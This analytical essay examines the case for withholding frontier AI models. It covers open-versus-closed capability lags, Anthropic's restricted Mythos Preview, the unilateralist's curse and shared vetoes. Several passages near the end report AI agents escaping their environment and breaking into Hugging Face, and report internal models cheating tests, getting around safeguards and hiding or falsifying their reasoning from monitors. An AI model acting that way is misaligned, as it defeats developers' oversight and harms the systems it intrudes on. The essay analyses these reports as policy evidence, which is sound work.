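In April 2022, OpenAI restricted access to DALL-E 2, which generates images from text descriptions. It screened users, filtered their requests and the resulting images, and never published the weights. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew found no clear case of anyone using it to make particularly offensive images. But Stability released the weights of Stable Diffusion on August 22, 2022, a few days after a leaked copy appeared online, and people soon used the model to make pornography.

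Casper, Christoffersen and Yew think OpenAI shares responsibility, because it proved that such a model could work and published many of the details. They argue that knowing something is possible makes a copy easier to fund. Stability confirmed that DALL-E 2 was one of its main inspirations, but latent diffusion had been public since December 2021, about four months before DALL-E 2 appeared. If OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 completely secret, Stability might have had more trouble raising money or less reason to hurry, but it would still have had the method.

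Former staff can rebuild a capability faster than strangers because they remember what worked. The founders of Black Forest Labs, who had worked at Stability, needed about five months to produce a rival to its models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022. They held it back, partly because they worried about starting a race, but OpenAI started one by launching ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

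Keeping a model entirely private stops rivals from distilling it to catch up, because they can't collect its answers as they could from a hosted model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes talk among US officials of restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. A developer that wants to slow its competitors therefore gains more from withholding a model completely than from hosting it with strict filters, but it earns nothing from customers for the model.

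### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag between the release of a closed model and that of an equally good open-weight one roughly indicates how long a capability stays out of unrestricted use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score.

Epoch's researchers found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than it.

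The measured lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times using random samples of the results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so on central estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

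The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives the most recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting the days an open model took to reach a score a closed model had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, he estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October, reports that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a different set of tests.

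| Measured by | Ability | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
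| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures in the table come from different tests and methods, so they show whether the lag grew or shrank only where the same organisation repeated its own measurement. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch found that the general lag had widened slightly.

The real lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose technical faults can make the models look worse than they are.

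Epoch also leaves out models without enough public test results. If a developer withholds its best model, outsiders can't test it, so open models appear closer to the frontier than they are. The measured lag becomes less reliable as developers withhold more models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The company thought the model was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites this as a case of a company withholding a model because it had crossed a high risk threshold. Epoch AI later estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks.

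OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. It was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so completing the attack doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

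AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which moved ahead again by completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so OpenAI must have been close to matching Mythos Preview's ability before it knew what Anthropic would do. Even if Anthropic had deleted its model in April, OpenAI would still have offered a comparable one that month. But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5, so it could monitor users and block dangerous requests.

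People without such supervision had to wait longer. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. That was premature, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed American models. In August, Epoch AI found that the highest level of hacking ability was still available only through OpenAI and Anthropic.

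Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, not the April preview, but the result suggests that unrestricted access to this level of ability came about seven months after Anthropic's April announcement.

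Anthropic had relaxed its own restrictions well before then. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The organisations it had chosen in April therefore had access about two months before the public got a filtered version, and about seven months before anyone could download a similar model.

### The unilateralist's curse

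As more developers acquire the same capability, it becomes more likely that at least one will release it, even if most think it shouldn't be released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They consider a group in which everyone wants to do good and anyone can take an action that affects the rest. If each person acts on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should.

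This happens because people misjudge whether an action would help or harm. Some will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic, and the action happens if even one person is optimistic enough to take it. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish. The scientist most likely to publish is the one who most underestimates the danger. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

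Suppose n developers hold equally capable models, and each independently has a probability p of releasing its weights. The probability that a particular developer holds back is 1 − p, so the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one release is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder of the weights independently has a 10% chance of releasing them, the chance of at least one release is 41% with five holders and 88% with twenty.

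A developer that commits never to release reduces the risk most while it is ahead of all others. By the same formula, its commitment lowers the risk from 10% to zero if it is the only holder, from 41% to 34% if it is one of five, and from 88% to 86% if it is one of twenty.

The 10% is only an illustration, and real developers don't decide independently. They may read the same safety test results, answer to the same government or follow the same industry norms. If they all reached the same decision every time, the risk would stay at 10% however many developers there were. Competition can raise every developer's p before any release, because a developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next month has less reason to hold back.

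Developers also differ in how willing they are to release. If four developers each have a 2% chance of releasing a model and a fifth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one releases is 54%. Persuading the four cautious developers to be more careful would hardly reduce it. For open weights, the developers that matter most are companies like Moonshot and Z.AI, whose business already involves publishing models.

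One release was enough to make a full-size version of GPT-2 public, even though discussion had persuaded several others who had replicated the model to wait. On August 20, 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. One student, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his but changed his mind after discussing it with others, including people at OpenAI. Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs two days after OpenAI's post. They argued, in part, that this was reasonable because other people could do the same work.

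### What a shared veto would change

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. They could, for example, discuss the decision first or defer to the group's judgement. A strict version would give each member of the group a veto. Suppose five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful release. The chance of release would be 41% if any one of them could release the model alone, but requiring all five to agree would reduce it to one in 100,000.

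A veto also makes it easier to block a useful release. Suppose the release would be beneficial and each developer has a 90% chance of recognising this. Five developers would all approve it only 59% of the time, and twenty only 12% of the time. Under majority voting, five developers would approve the beneficial release more than 99% of the time and the harmful one less than 1% of the time. These figures again assume that the developers make independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same faulty safety test, voting would not correct the error.

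A veto over an open-weight release is easier to justify than a veto over most other decisions, because a developer can reverse a delay but not a release. It is harder to justify if the delay does serious harm, for instance by keeping useful tools from hospitals or people defending computer systems.

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea that people should generally avoid acting alone. When more people can each act alone, a reckless release becomes more likely, but so does the exposure of wrongdoing or the publication of an unpopular discovery. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that everyone in the group wanted to serve the common good. But companies with a veto over one another's products might use it to protect their profits. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President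 Trump, have already accused closed-model developers of seeking rules that would keep out competitors.

Governments could block releases instead, but their rules would have to cover developers who release open-weight models. MacCarthy says the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes these models, even though nobody can reverse their release. He proposes reviewing open and closed models alike and banning any that fail. He accepts that people abroad could evade a ban, but thinks it would still apply to Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, making a banned model much harder for ordinary users to obtain. Applying a ban to developers and hosts elsewhere would require international agreement, especially with China.

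### Time for defence or a lead for others

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. While only selected organisations can use the most capable system, they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue more broadly for delay. They accept that image generators capable of producing abusive content were probably inevitable, but think a later arrival would have given regulators and safety researchers more time to prepare.

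This time helps only if defenders use it well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A flaw that Mythos Preview discovered in April would therefore remain dangerous until the fix reached people's computers. Seven months is a long time for a company that updates its software every week, but it may be too short for a hospital that can't easily replace old equipment.

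The main argument against acting alone is that others will continue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Sacks has warned that restricting access to the best American models would undermine US strategy (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

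Bessent's argument is much stronger against pausing training than against withholding a finished model. A developer that withholds a model can keep using it to build the next one, as Anthropic could with Model 2. It loses sales, which may eventually limit how many chips it can buy, but it doesn't immediately lose its technical lead. It may protect that lead by preventing rivals from distilling the model.

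Suppose the laboratory that trained model M is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops all further work. If the rival continues at the same speed, it will catch up in four months. After that, the pause no longer keeps the world from having anything as capable as M, though it still prevents whatever the laboratory would have built next. The delay could be longer if the rival had relied on copying the laboratory's ideas, or shorter if frustrated researchers left to join the rival.

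Developers have not tested a long pause, but OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a company can pause briefly and partially without losing its position. OpenAI restricted its internal work on the model in August 2026 and delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also paused parts of its frontier-model development that month, after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1 OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

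OpenAI had time to add restrictions, and no rival appears to have gained a lasting advantage from the delay. But the delay lasted only a few weeks, and researchers might need far more time to solve the underlying safety problems. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a model reliably pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Like other industry leaders, he wanted limits that would apply to every developer.

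Such appeals deserve some suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down together would have reason to support checks that could verify that others were complying. It might still object to a particular bill, so its lobbying doesn't settle whether the appeal was sincere.

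### Models that staff think no one should release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

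The people Mills interviewed gave two main reasons. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or made it misleading.

Some staff thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer the public only narrower products based on them, such as tools for science or business. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

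An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began during training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

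The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how widespread these views are or how much of the models each person had seen. But the account is consistent with what Pachocki and other senior researchers have written under their own names.

Anthropic's reply is right that withholding a model has a weakness as a safety measure. Keeping the model inside the company removes most of the people who might misuse it, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes could still cause harm through internal use alone. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that gives such a model access to its code, computers and research takes on this risk even if no customer uses the model.

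For that kind of danger, the developer would have to stop running the model or restrict what it can do inside the company, and perhaps stop training stronger ones. Staff could press for this by threatening to resign together, as OpenAI's employees did when they made the board reinstate Sam Altman. But if only one company's staff did so, the other company could continue. Employees who wanted to stop the work everywhere would need an agreement covering both companies and the developers close behind them.
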